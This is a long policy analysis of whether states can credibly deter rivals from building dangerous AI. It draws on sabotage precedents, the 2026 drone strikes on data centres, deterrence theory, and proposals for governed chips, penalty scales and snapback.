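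An agreement on governed chips could limit dispersal by requiring states to keep large numbers of chips in registered places. This would help inspectors, but the registry would also be a list of targets. A state that feared attack would have a reason to keep some chips off it even if it had no plan to break the rules. The threat of sabotage could therefore weaken the inspections that states are supposed to rely on to judge when sabotage is justified. Aarne and Petrie's proposed registry is much easier to justify if states use it only for inspections, but a rival that has learned where the chips are could still use that information to plan an attack.

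### Does sabotage only delay?

MIRI thinks sabotage would slow AI development but probably wouldn't stop it. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can go back to the last good one. They can also replace damaged chips and move work to another site. In two series of tabletop exercises, in which people play the governments involved, MIRI's author often saw the United States and China covertly sabotage each other's projects. Both sides kept developing AI, but more slowly. This is weak evidence, as MIRI acknowledges, because the players acted on their own ideas about what sabotage could achieve.

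Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM may only buy time. They want it to prevent dangerous projects for some years, until states can agree on something easier to verify. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, puts the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months at about 25%. The estimate takes the United States as the leader and multiplies three guesses:

- a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless
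- a 60% chance that China would then delay American development by six months or more
- a 60% chance that the United States would back down

The figure is useful mainly for showing where people disagree. Someone who thought the United States had only a 20% chance of backing down would get about 8%.

Delaying a rival also achieves more in AI than it did in most earlier arms programmes. At recent growth rates, a state whose stock of chips stops growing for a year loses more than half of its share of the world's computing power, whereas a nuclear bomb that arrives a year late works just as well.

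Sabotage may also become harder to repeat. Barnett and Scher suggest that each attack could use up a method, because the target repairs the weakness and improves its defences. The threat might therefore be much weaker by the fifth year than in the first.

### What did attacks on nuclear programmes achieve?

Four attacks on nuclear programmes offer the closest precedents.

| Attack | Damage | Delay | Reaction |
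|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, Iraq, 1981 | Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor before it started | Disputed | Iraq turned to secret uranium enrichment |
| Al Kibar, Syria, 2007 | Israeli aircraft destroyed an unfinished reactor | No known attempt to rebuild | Syria denied having a reactor and didn't retaliate |
| Stuxnet, Iran, about 2009 to 2010 | Malicious software damaged about 1,000 centrifuges | Estimates range from very little to two years | Iran replaced the centrifuges |
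| Iran, June 2025 | Israel and the United States bombed the main enrichment sites | Early estimates ranged from a few months to two years | Iran fired missiles and suspended cooperation with inspectors |

The raid on Osirak ended Iraq's most visible route to a bomb, but it may have made Iraq more determined. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued that Iraq had only been drifting towards a weapons option, and that the attack led Saddam Hussein to begin a dedicated secret programme. That programme employed thousands of people by the 1991 Gulf War. Others think that Iraq would have sought a bomb anyway and that the raid gained valuable years. Either way, Iraq's later work was harder for outsiders to see.

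Israel's raid on Syria's reactor is the clearest success. The reactor was a single building that Syria had apparently built with North Korean help and couldn't easily replace. Israel didn't publicly admit responsibility until 2018, which made it easier for Syria's government to pretend that nothing important had happened. That silence reduced the risk of war, but it also made the raid less useful as a public warning to others.

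Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. MIRI cites an estimate that it affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. American officials told the journalist David Sanger that the wider cyber campaign had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Sceptics pointed out that Iran's output of enriched uranium kept growing. The operators took some time to realise that the failures were deliberate, and until then Stuxnet could slow Iran's programme but not deter it.

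The 2025 bombing did far more damage. American intelligence analysts initially estimated a delay of a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. Afterwards, inspectors couldn't account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium that Iran had already produced. A finished AI model would be even harder to find, since the state could copy it. The attack also did not end the conflict, and the United States and Israel struck Iran again in February 2026.

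A state that imports all its AI chips and keeps them in one or two places would be in much the same position as Syria. A state with its own chip industry would be more like Iran, because it has the engineers and factories to rebuild and could hide the work. These four cases may also make sabotage look better than it would be against a major power. None of the targets had nuclear weapons or matched the attacker's military strength, so Israel and the United States could reasonably expect to survive any retaliation. Governments also tend to attack only when they think they can succeed, so the cases leave out programmes that looked too dangerous or too well protected to strike.

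### Attacks on data centres in 2026

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Iran confirmed targeting them, and that the Uptime Institute, an industry body, considered this the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider. *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026) reports that Iran was retaliating against Gulf states for the American and Israeli strikes that had killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

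The damage lasted for months. Amazon described structural damage, power cuts and water damage from firefighting (Fortune, 2026). At the end of April, it expected repairs to take several more months (Arab News, *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*, 2026). In mid-September, MSN's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026) reported that a damaged site in Abu Dhabi and the one in Bahrain were still mostly offline. Tangermann (2026), in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*, reported that some customers had lost data permanently.

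So a few drones can put a data centre out of use for more than six months, which is Delaney's threshold for a meaningful delay. But that threshold applies to a whole country's AI development. Amazon told its customers to move to other regions, and a state with spare capacity could likewise move a training run to another data centre, unless it had gathered all its opened chips in the damaged building.

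In October 2026, Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. Ukraine was retaliating for Russian strikes on its own data centres, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* describes two strikes in two days, the second of which put parts of a 63-megawatt site in Kaluga offline. A third strike hit a site in Vladimir, according to DCD's *Third strike on Yandex data center in Russia*.

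KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions* says the attacks were apparently aimed at Russia's plans to develop its own AI. If so, they are the closest real example of MAIM's upper steps. It is too early to say how far they have set Russia back. Even Russia's largest data centre is small by current standards. The complex the Emirates plan in Abu Dhabi would use about 80 times as much power.

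The Ukrainian strikes show that nuclear weapons don't automatically protect a state's data centres. But Ukraine was already fighting Russia for its survival, so it had much less to fear from escalation than a country at peace would. Neither Iran nor Ukraine offered to spare the data centres if the owner stopped an AI project, so although their attacks are good evidence of the damage strikes can do, they provide very little evidence about whether threatening such strikes would deter a state.

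Iran's response also shows how a state might retaliate against sabotage. Balents (2026), in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready*, writes that Iran's Revolutionary Guard followed the March strikes with a list of dozens of other targets run by American companies, including Microsoft and Google. A state that loses a data centre to sabotage can attack similar buildings abroad, including in third countries with weaker air defences. The United States has more of these buildings to lose than any other country, so it may be more reluctant to sabotage a rival's.

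### Could the threat make an early attack more likely?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that a state has a reason for preventive war if it believes that advanced AI will bring its rival decisive power, even if that belief is wrong. Rehman and colleagues fear that MAIM would add to this danger by making each side watch the other for signs of a breakthrough and keep attacks ready in case it finds one. They also note that the threat could fail completely if a state gets superintelligence before its rivals strike, because it may then be able to stop them from striking. This gives the rivals a reason to strike early and the state a reason to hurry.

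Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these pressures come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models. In that case, limited sabotage with clear warnings would be safer. This reply works if the alternative to MAIM is an uncontrolled race, but it is weaker if states could instead promise not to attack and have some way to check on each other.

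Mazarr, one of RAND's three critics, has since proposed such an alternative, called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would improve its intelligence about the other, keep investing in AI to avoid falling far behind, and protect its society against AI-related threats. Mazarr also favours hiding, dispersing and fortifying data centres, which the MAIM proposal discourages. Resilient Equilibrium depends on a prediction that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment gives one side lasting control. If progress is sudden, the promise not to attack could be hard to keep.

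The two approaches conflict most over what happens after someone breaks the seal on a governed chip. Suppose two states have promised never to attack each other's data centres, and one of them breaks the seals on 50,000 chips. The other has given up its most direct way of stopping a training run on those chips. It would have to rely on sanctions or cutoffs that may take effect too late. The states could write an exception into the promise for large-scale tampering confirmed by inspectors. But inspectors can confirm it only if the violator lets them in, so the states would also have to decide in advance whether a refusal counts as proof.

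## Can rival powers believe each other's threats?

The penalties in the previous sections deter a state only if it expects others to impose them. This expectation, r in the decision rule, depends on four beliefs, and a discovered chip break can weaken each of them.

| What the target has to believe | Why a discovered chip break can weaken the belief |
|---|---|
| Others can hurt it (capability) | It has stockpiled parts, or has opened every chip that a lapsed licence could have stopped |
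| Others will accept the cost to themselves (willingness) | Its retaliation would hurt them at once, while the harm from the opened chips may be years away |
| It knows what triggers the penalty (clarity) | A broken seal could mean tampering, a bad repair or a factory fault |
| It will escape the penalty if it complies (assurance) | It expects its rivals to restrict its chips whatever it does |

Suppose a government learns from an agent inside a rival's military data centre that engineers there have opened 2,000 governed chips. The rival says the engineers were repairing faults. The government can't publish its evidence without endangering the agent. Its advisers think there is a 50% chance that the violation will grow and cost their country $30 billion five years from now. They think sanctions have a 50% chance of preventing this, but expect the rival to respond with an export ban that costs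 their country $10 billion immediately.

Sanctions are then worth 0.5 × 0.5 × $30 billion, or $7.5 billion, which is less than they cost. A government that considered only this case would not impose them. A rival that can make the same calculation would expect this, so the threat wouldn't have deterred the tampering. Theories of credible threats are mostly about how a state can change this calculation, or its rival's view of it.

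### Giving up the choice

Schelling argued in *The Art of Commitment* that a state can make a threat believable by giving up the option of not carrying it out. An army that burns the bridge behind it has to fight if the enemy keeps advancing, so the enemy has to decide whether it wants that fight. In one of Schelling's examples, Chiang Kai-shek, the leader of Taiwan, moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, an island close to the Chinese mainland. The troops could hardly have left under fire, so Chiang was committed to defending the island, and the United States was largely committed too.

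A government could commit itself in a similar way with a law that halts chip exports as soon as inspectors confirm that a certain number of chips have been opened. Its leaders would then have to get the law repealed to do nothing. But a rival will look for a way out they have left themselves. Schelling thought that when deterrence fails, it is usually because someone saw an option that the threatening side had failed to remove. American sanctions laws often leave such an option by letting the president waive a penalty in the national interest.

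The government also has to commit to the penalty before the rival opens a chip. Until then, only the rival can prevent a clash, by leaving its chips alone. Afterwards, a government that hasn't committed itself has to choose between imposing the penalty and accepting the rival's claim that it was making repairs.

Some leaders have simply announced that their response would be automatic. In 1959 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to hold Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically". In October 1962 President Kennedy promised a full retaliatory response against the Soviet Union if anyone launched a nuclear missile from Cuba at a country in the Western hemisphere. Schelling thought Kennedy's threat had some credibility, but he doubted that a government that has to look responsible can keep relying on a reputation for impulsiveness.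 A threat to wreck world trade over 2,000 chips would be hard to believe for the same reason.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to show that they mean a threat. They can tie their hands by exposing themselves to a penalty if they back down, usually punishment by voters or other domestic audiences. Or they can sink costs by spending money in advance, for example on mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal. Leaders in the model do better on average by tying their hands, despite the greater risk of war, because they lose nothing if the other side gives way, whereas money spent on a signal is gone even if the threat works.

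A president who pledged on television to punish any state that opened its chips would find it harder to back down. Chinese leaders don't face competitive elections, but the political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss has argued that they can also signal resolve by allowing nationalist protests, which are risky to stop once they have begun.

Secret evidence makes this kind of commitment much weaker. Voters can't punish a president for ignoring a violation they never hear about. In the example, the government could drop the matter and only a few officials would know. A state that expects only foreign intelligence agencies to discover its tampering therefore has less reason to believe a public pledge to punish it.

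Sunk costs don't depend on an audience in the same way. Quek, in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds two types of signal, including "reducible costs", which a state incurs in advance but can partly recover if it carries out its threat. In Quek's experiments, every type could improve credibility when the costs were high, but reducible costs could do so even when they were low.

A stockpile of rare earths is expensive to buy, but becomes much more valuable if the rival answers sanctions with an export ban. If a stockpile reduced the damage in the example from $10 billion to $6 billion, sanctions worth $7.5 billion would make sense. The rival could see the stockpile and repeat the calculation. A stockpile seems more reliable than a speech because it makes the government more willing to act as well as making it look more willing.

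### Contests of resolve between nuclear powers

If both states have nuclear weapons, neither can credibly threaten a deliberate attack that would lead to its own destruction. Schelling proposed a threat that "leaves something to chance" instead. One state takes a step, such as a blockade or a limited strike, that raises the risk of events getting out of control. The other must then accept that risk or back down.

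Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, describes such a crisis as a contest of resolve. Powell defines a state's resolve, R, as the greatest risk of suffering a nuclear strike that it will run in order to prevail. A simple way to write this is

R = L / X

where L is what the state loses by giving way and X is what it loses in a nuclear war, both compared with getting what it wants.

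Suppose leaders treat a nuclear war as a loss of $100 trillion. A state that would lose $100 billion by giving way should accept a risk of war of up to 0.1%, and one that would lose $1 trillion should accept up to 1%. If both states know which of them will accept more risk, no crisis occurs, because the other gains nothing by raising the risk and gives way at the start. Powell finds that crises arise only when this is uncertain, so that each side may think the other will back down first.

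Good verification could establish what happened, including how many chips were opened, and still leave both sides unsure who would back down, because inspectors can't measure how much a rival's leaders value the computing power.

The formula also shows why beliefs about superintelligence matter so much. If leaders think losing the race to build it would be half as bad as a nuclear war, they should be willing to run a 50% risk of one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider a preventive war especially plausible if the leading state can't or won't credibly promise not to use its AI to dominate others. If rivals believed such a promise, they would expect to lose less by holding back, and so would be willing to run less risk.

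States can also gain resolve by becoming less vulnerable, but Powell's analysis of missile defence shows a danger in this. Defences would make a hostile new nuclear state somewhat more likely to back down, but they would also lead the United States to press its interests harder. Unless the defences were extremely effective, this would probably raise the chance of a nuclear weapon hitting the United States. A stockpile of rare earths is much less provocative than a missile shield, but a government that no longer fears retaliation might still be quicker to punish on doubtful evidence.

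### Does past resolve matter?

In the example, sanctions cost $2.5 billion more than they are expected to save. They would still make sense if the reputation they gave the government for punishing violations was worth more than $2.5 billion in later disputes. Schelling thought this was the main reason for many American commitments. He argued that if the United States failed to react in one place, Soviet leaders wouldn't believe it would react in another.

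Press (2004), in *The Credibility of Power*, used evidence from the 1930s to challenge the view that a state's past behaviour determines whether its threats are believed. Britain and France had repeatedly backed down, but German leaders didn't judge their threats by that record. They believed the threats while the military balance favoured Britain and France, and dismissed them once it favoured Germany. Press concludes that in a crisis, leaders judge threats by the current stakes and balance of power.

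Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, reply that a state's past behaviour should not be separated from its perceived interests, because that behaviour shapes what others think its interests are. By the time a crisis begins, leaders may talk only about those interests and not about the events that shaped their view. So the effect of reputation should be easiest to see earlier, when a state is deciding whether to start a dispute.

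Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo give Argentina's 1982 invasion of the Falkland Islands as one example. Argentina's foreign minister thought Britain wouldn't fight for the islands because it had generally negotiated over its former possessions since the Suez crisis of 1956, most recently over Rhodesia. Someone who studied only the weeks after the invasion would miss this reasoning. In statistical tests, they also found a strong relationship between a country's conduct in past disputes and its chance of facing a new one, though the relationship was less clear when the disputes were over different issues.

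An experiment by Tingley and Walter supports the same conclusion. Participants played a game in which a defender faced a series of challengers. Those who had seen the defender back down were significantly more likely to challenge it. The experiment isolates the effect of reputation well, but its participants had much less at stake than a government does, and no intelligence agencies to tell them about the defender's real interests.

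The reply to Press is more relevant to chips than his original finding, because a state decides whether to open its chips before a crisis begins. A firm response to the first violation therefore probably has value beyond its immediate effect. But a government can't assume that toughness over tariffs will make its threats about chips more believable. Once others discover a violation, Press's original finding becomes more important, and the violator will look mainly at how much the others would lose by acting now.

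A threat can fail even when the target fully believes it. In an article for War on the Rocks, the political scientist Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain argues that Saddam Hussein expected the United States to act against Iraq in 2003 and resisted anyway. Either the United States was demanding something he valued more than avoiding war, or he doubted that giving in would save him. In the decision rule, r was already high, and raising it further would have achieved nothing.

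### Why small violations are hardest to punish

MAIM's critics warn of salami slicing, also called salami tactics, in which a state advances by steps too small to seem worth resisting. Schelling compared the problem to telling a child not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with bare feet in the water, then stands up, then begins to wade, and no single step seems worth an argument. *Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021) traces the term at least to the late 1940s, when the Hungarian communist leader Mátyás Rákosi boasted of slicing away his rivals' parties. According to Maass, the tactic is more attractive when retaliation would be damaging, when each step is easy to take and unlikely to be reversed, and when the state can calm fears that it will go further.

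Chip tampering can meet all of these conditions. Suppose that each opened chip harms other states by $50,000 and that sanctions would cost them $10 billion. Sanctions would then be worth imposing only if a state opened more than 200,000 chips. A state that opened 2,000 a month would have opened 100,000 after four years and two months. If other states judged each month separately, they would see only $100 million of new harm and never respond.

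Rival powers would do better to judge the whole series, but they can't tell from the first batch whether there will be a second. The state responsible has good reason to call the first batch a mistake, and a data-centre operator could easily blame a repair. Schelling noted that an intruder who meets resistance can claim the intrusion was accidental or unauthorised, which avoids both the penalty and the embarrassment of backing down.

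A state may also cheat on a smaller scale because it takes its rivals' threats seriously. In a later model of nuclear crises, Powell finds that a challenger uses less military power when the defender is more likely to have the greater resolve. Similarly, a state might open a few hundred chips because it expects a strong response to opening tens of thousands. Its rivals would then have deterred the large violation but would still face small ones that are harder to punish.

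Schelling suggested that an occasional unreasonable response might help deterrence. If a state sometimes punishes a minor offence severely, others can't be sure which offences are safe to commit. This could work between rivals who have many small disputes, but it would damage an agreement on chips because honest states would fear a severe penalty for an ordinary repair.

### How the United States has responded to Chinese hacking

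State hacking has the same features as a secret chip break. Governments can usually work out who was responsible but have trouble proving it in public, the harm is often uncertain or delayed, and sanctions invite retaliation. US responses to Chinese hacking have varied widely.

In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with stealing trade secrets from companies. In April 2015 President Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions for hacking, and that summer newspapers reported that officials were preparing to use it against Chinese companies. Shortly before President Xi's visit to Washington in September, he sent a senior security official, Meng Jianzhu, to negotiate. On 25 September the two presidents announced an understanding that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of business secrets to help its own companies.

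The threat had all four parts of credibility. The United States could cut Chinese companies off from American banks and customers, and the officials preparing the sanctions seemed willing to do so. The demand was narrow, and the state visit served as a deadline. The United States held back the sanctions once China had agreed, so compliance brought a visible reward.

The threat produced a public commitment and probably some restraint, but only for a few years. In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported that break-ins by groups based in China had fallen by about 90% in two years. But it dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the understanding, and thought Chinese military reforms had contributed. Some hackers may also have become better at hiding. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise, and prosecutors charged two more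 men over a campaign that had allegedly continued throughout.

Salt Typhoon is the American name for a Chinese state hacking group that broke into telephone and internet companies. The campaign became public in autumn 2024. The hackers collected large numbers of call records and reached systems carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps. By August 2025 the FBI had counted at least 200 American victims and activity in 80 countries.

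| | Commercial theft, 2014 to 2015 | Salt Typhoon, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Stealing trade secrets for companies | Spying through communications networks |
| American demand | Stop one specific practice | No comparable public demand |
| Penalty | Charges, then a threat of sanctions on companies | Sanctions on one contractor and a $10 million reward for information |
| Main cost of going further | Harm to a state visit | Harm to a trade truce, with rare earths at stake |
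| Outcome | A promise and a temporary decline | Wider sanctions reportedly shelved |

The Treasury sanctioned the contractor, Sichuan Juxinhe, in January 2025. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that the administration had dropped plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security over the campaign, because officials didn't want to endanger the truce that Trump and Xi had just reached. If the report is right, the United States decided against the wider penalty even though it had identified the group behind a very large intrusion.

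The two cases involve different kinds of conduct, so they don't show that American resolve collapsed between them. The United States also spies on foreign communications, so it has never treated ordinary espionage as a violation as it does commercial theft. In 2015, the year of the understanding, it learned that hackers had taken the personnel records of about 21.5 million people from a government agency. Officials suspected China, but the Obama administration imposed no sanctions for that breach either.

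China's ability to retaliate did change, and by 2025 it had shown that it could hurt American manufacturers within weeks by restricting rare earths. This change supports Press's view that current interests and power matter most. Even so, the United States does not always give way. It issued its rule on rented computing power in November 2026 despite the same risk of retaliation.

Violating a chip agreement might draw a stronger response than Salt Typhoon did because it would break an explicit commitment, as commercial cyber theft did after the 2015 US-China agreement. But a violation in a secret military building, known only through a human source, would look much more like espionage.

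### What Washington and Beijing have said about AI

American policy statements describe AI as valuable and threatened but are vague about how the United States would respond to theft or attack. An October 2024 national security memorandum made protecting American AI from foreign spies a "top-tier intelligence priority". The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan warned against adversaries free-riding on American innovation. In July 2026, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues found in *AI Security Priorities* that the United States had still made no clear commitments about what it would do if a foreign state stole an AI model or attacked an AI company. They argue that adversaries could reasonably consider the risk acceptable.

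The paper, by researchers from the security company Irregular, RAND and other organisations, draws on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 experts. It calls for a national AI deterrence strategy, with a detailed and mostly classified document to guide officials and a short public statement of what adversaries should broadly expect, including economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences. It also calls for independent researchers to work out how the severity of a response should vary with the offence, and notes that no government office is currently responsible for this.

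Gekker and colleagues also recognise that public proof is hard to provide, so a strategy has to set out how the government will act when the accused state denies responsibility. They warn that rigid commitments could force the government into a bad response, that loose ones may not convince anyone, and that publicly naming an AI company as a strategic asset could attract attackers by advertising its value and weaknesses.

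The proposal is about protecting American AI from theft and sabotage. It doesn't cover a rival that breaks open its own chips or trains a forbidden model. A government could adopt all of it, and other states still wouldn't know how that government would respond if one of them broke open its chips.

The Chinese government has mostly stated what others shouldn't do. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, it urged states to "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage". Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposed disrupting AI supply chains through "unilateral coercive measures" and forming exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development. In July 2025, its action plan called for international cooperation on AI safety and governance, and the premier, Li Qiang, proposed a new world organisation for AI. The government can also retaliate under its Anti-Foreign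 Sanctions Law of 2021, which allows it to penalise people and companies that help to carry out foreign sanctions against China.

Chinese strategists use ideas about credibility that an American reader would recognise. *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook that Peng Guangqian and Yao Youzhi edited for China's Academy of Military Science, says a deterring state needs strength, the determination to use it, and a way to make the opponent aware of both. But the Chinese word for deterrence, *weishe*, is broader than the English one. According to the textbook, it covers both dissuading an opponent from doing something and persuading it to do what it ought to do. Schelling called the second compellence.

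This difference could cause misunderstandings. An American official might describe a threat against chip tampering as purely deterrent, while a Chinese reader takes it as an attempt to force China to accept a weaker position. American statements make that reading more plausible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the AI Action Plan calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". A government that publicly aims to win will find it hard to assure its rival that compliance would be safe.

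The United States and China have made at least one shared statement of restraint. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was easy to accept because neither side had to give up anything it was known to want. It included no way to check compliance and no penalty for violations.

### Would leaders who restrain themselves also punish others?

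Barnett is more optimistic about leaders' willingness to punish violations. He accepts that they might hesitate to commit to this, especially to using force, but argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably also be worried enough to enforce restraint on others. He gives no evidence for this, although it fits Press's view that threats are believable when important interests are at stake.

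Fearon's theory gives the argument some more support. A state that shuts down profitable AI projects gives up benefits that a less worried state would keep, so its rivals can learn something about how it sees the danger. If it gives up $200 billion in benefits, its leaders must value restraint at least that much. Sanctions cost only $10 billion in the earlier example, so the leaders could well be ready to impose them over a serious violation.

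The same sacrifice is much weaker evidence that the leaders would use military force. If a nuclear war is valued at a loss of $100 trillion, the sacrifice shows only that they would accept a 0.2% risk of one. They may be willing to accept a higher risk, but their rival can't infer that from their restraint. A leader could sincerely be willing to give up a technology but not to attack a nuclear power's data centres, which is a very different sacrifice.

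The ban on biological weapons tested whether a country would punish a rival for violations. The United States gave up its programme in 1969, and both it and the Soviet Union later joined a treaty banning such weapons, but the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected a violation, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president admitted the truth only in 1992. The United States complained publicly but never imposed a serious penalty on its main rival, even though it had given up its own programme.

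Barnett could fairly reply that governments considered biological weapons less useful and less dangerous than he assumes advanced AI to be in his scenario. President Nixon gave up the weapons partly because the military had little need for them. But ambiguous evidence also made enforcement harder, and greater concern about AI wouldn't remove that problem.

A clearer violation had a different result. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the 1972 treaty on missile defences prohibited it. Nobody could mistake its construction for an accident. The United States eventually said it wouldn't conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons until the Soviet Union corrected the violation. Soviet leaders agreed in 1989 to dismantle the radar, though by then they also had many other reasons to want better relations.

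Barnett's argument has another weakness if several states share the burden of enforcement. Each may be very worried about a violation and still prefer that another state pay for the sanctions. A rival could exploit this by threatening to retaliate against whichever government acts first.

Great concern about AI's dangers can even make it less believable that a state would respond to a violation in the obvious way, by leaving the agreement too and resuming its own AI development. A leader who stopped because of economic rivalry could easily do that, but one who stopped because AI might kill everyone would be adding to the danger, and the violator would know it. Barnett's reasoning therefore works best for penalties that hurt the violator without restarting the race.

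### What could make the threats more credible?

States could agree on penalties of increasing severity before anyone breaks the rules. Each penalty has to be cheap enough for others to impose and expensive enough to deter the violation. In an earlier example, a state gained $20,000 from each chip it opened, so opening 2,000 chips would gain it $40 million. Suspending deliveries would deter the state if the suspension would cost it $200 million and it believed the chance of being caught and penalised was above 20%. If the suspension cost other states $50 million and prevented $100 million of harm, it would also be worth it for them to impose.

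An agreement might use a scale like this one, in which the numbers are again invented.

| Opened chips confirmed so far | Penalty | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | Extra inspections at the state's expense | An explanation for every chip |
| 101 to 5,000 | No new chip deliveries | Destruction of the opened chips |
| 5,001 to 20,000 | Licences withheld from some untouched chips | Destruction of the opened chips and inspection of other sites |
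| More than 20,000, or a refusal to admit inspectors | Broad sanctions, with further steps left open | A new settlement |

Counting the running total of opened chips, instead of judging each discovery separately, would stop a state from opening 100 chips every month without moving up the scale. The last column provides the assurance that a compellent threat needs. Gekker and colleagues advise keeping some flexibility, which makes most sense for the most severe response because nobody could credibly promise in advance to bomb a nuclear power, so that response is left open.

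Such a scale works only if someone confirms the number of chips. A government with secret evidence could ask international inspectors to visit a particular building without saying how it chose it. If the host refused, the refusal would be public and could itself trigger a penalty. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives members a similar right to demand a "challenge inspection", but none used it in the treaty's first 25 years. States seem to fear the political damage from making an accusation, or from a search that finds nothing. Routine random inspections avoid this problem because they don't require an accusation.

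Allies can make a penalty stronger and share its cost. In August 2025, agencies from 13 countries jointly described Salt Typhoon's methods and named three Chinese companies that had supported it. That made the accusation more convincing, but signing a warning costs far less than joining sanctions. Allies could more usefully promise to help whichever country the violator retaliates against. In the example, if partners covered $4 billion of the $10 billion loss, sanctions would become worthwhile, just as they would with the stockpile. The European Union's Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, lets member states respond jointly when a foreign state puts economic pressure on one of them, but the process can take many months, and a training run may be over by then.

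Automatic triggers go further by removing the decision to carry out a threat, as when an operating licence lapses. The closest diplomatic example is the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Normally, Russia or China could veto new United Nations sanctions. Under snapback, any participant could report a serious violation, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto could only block that vote, which would bring the sanctions back.

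Snapback prevented a veto from blocking the return of sanctions on Iran, but someone still had to trigger it, and other powers still had to enforce the sanctions. Iran began exceeding the nuclear agreement's limits in 2019, after the United States had left the agreement. Britain, France and Germany didn't trigger snapback until August 2025, only weeks before it was due to expire. The sanctions formally returned in September, but Russia and China refused to recognise them.

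A snapback against the United States or China would be even harder to set up. Each would have to accept in advance a procedure that its rivals could start and it couldn't block. The procedure could reliably cover only penalties that other states can impose themselves, such as suspending chip deliveries. Those states would still have to keep their own companies from selling while the violator offered them good prices and threatened anyone who refused.

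## Is an agreement steadier when chips enforce it or when states retaliate?

Snapback and agreed scales of penalties work only if states are willing to act after a violation. Rival powers could instead agree to use chips that block forbidden work, so that no state has to decide whether to punish. Aarne and Petrie compare the two approaches.

In a verification-based agreement, where chips only supply proof of compliance, the main punishment is a return to the race that everyone joined the agreement to avoid. If one state violates the norms or stops supplying proofs, the others will probably stop complying too.

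A ruleset-based agreement relies on denial, since a state that wants to cheat has to defeat its own chips first. The rules change only when all or most member states sign an update. Leaving is also slower. A state with a chip industry could start making chips without the mechanism, but the other states would have time to react. Aarne and Petrie point out that no state has a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips, and that states could deliberately keep it that way.

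When a verification-based agreement breaks down, every state can immediately use its large stock of unrestricted chips for forbidden projects. A ruleset-based agreement may instead break down for only one state.

### When does cheating pay?

The decision rule for a single state treats punishment as a fixed harm. When the punishment is a race, the harm depends on who wins and whether anyone survives it. Aarne and Petrie model this with two rival states and four quantities:

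- U(C) is the value to a state of continuing to cooperate, which they set at 1.
- U(W) is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe. If U(W) is 2, winning is worth twice as much as cooperating.
- P(doom) is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a great-power war or loss of control over AI.
- P(W|D) is the chance that a state wins the race, given that it was the first to defect and that no catastrophe occurs.

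Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. A state that defects first therefore gets something only if the race avoids a catastrophe and the state then wins. Multiplying these chances by the value of winning gives the expected value of defecting, and cooperation holds if this is less than the value of cooperating:

U(W)·(1 − P(doom))·P(W|D) < 1

In their main example, Aarne and Petrie set U(W) at 1.5 and P(doom) at 10%. Cooperation then holds if P(W|D) is below 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9), or about 0.74. A state would need almost three-to-one odds of winning before it preferred to defect. If U(W) is 2, the limit falls to about 0.56.

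The 10% figure draws on a 2023 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie assume the risk would be higher in an uncontrolled race. U(W) is harder to estimate. They say it would be between 2 and 10 if states valued territory and resources in proportion to how much they had, and close to 1 if states mostly wanted to keep what they have. Their choice of 1.5 is near the optimistic end. If U(W) is above about 2.2, the limit is below 0.5, so a state would rather race even if defecting first gave it no advantage.

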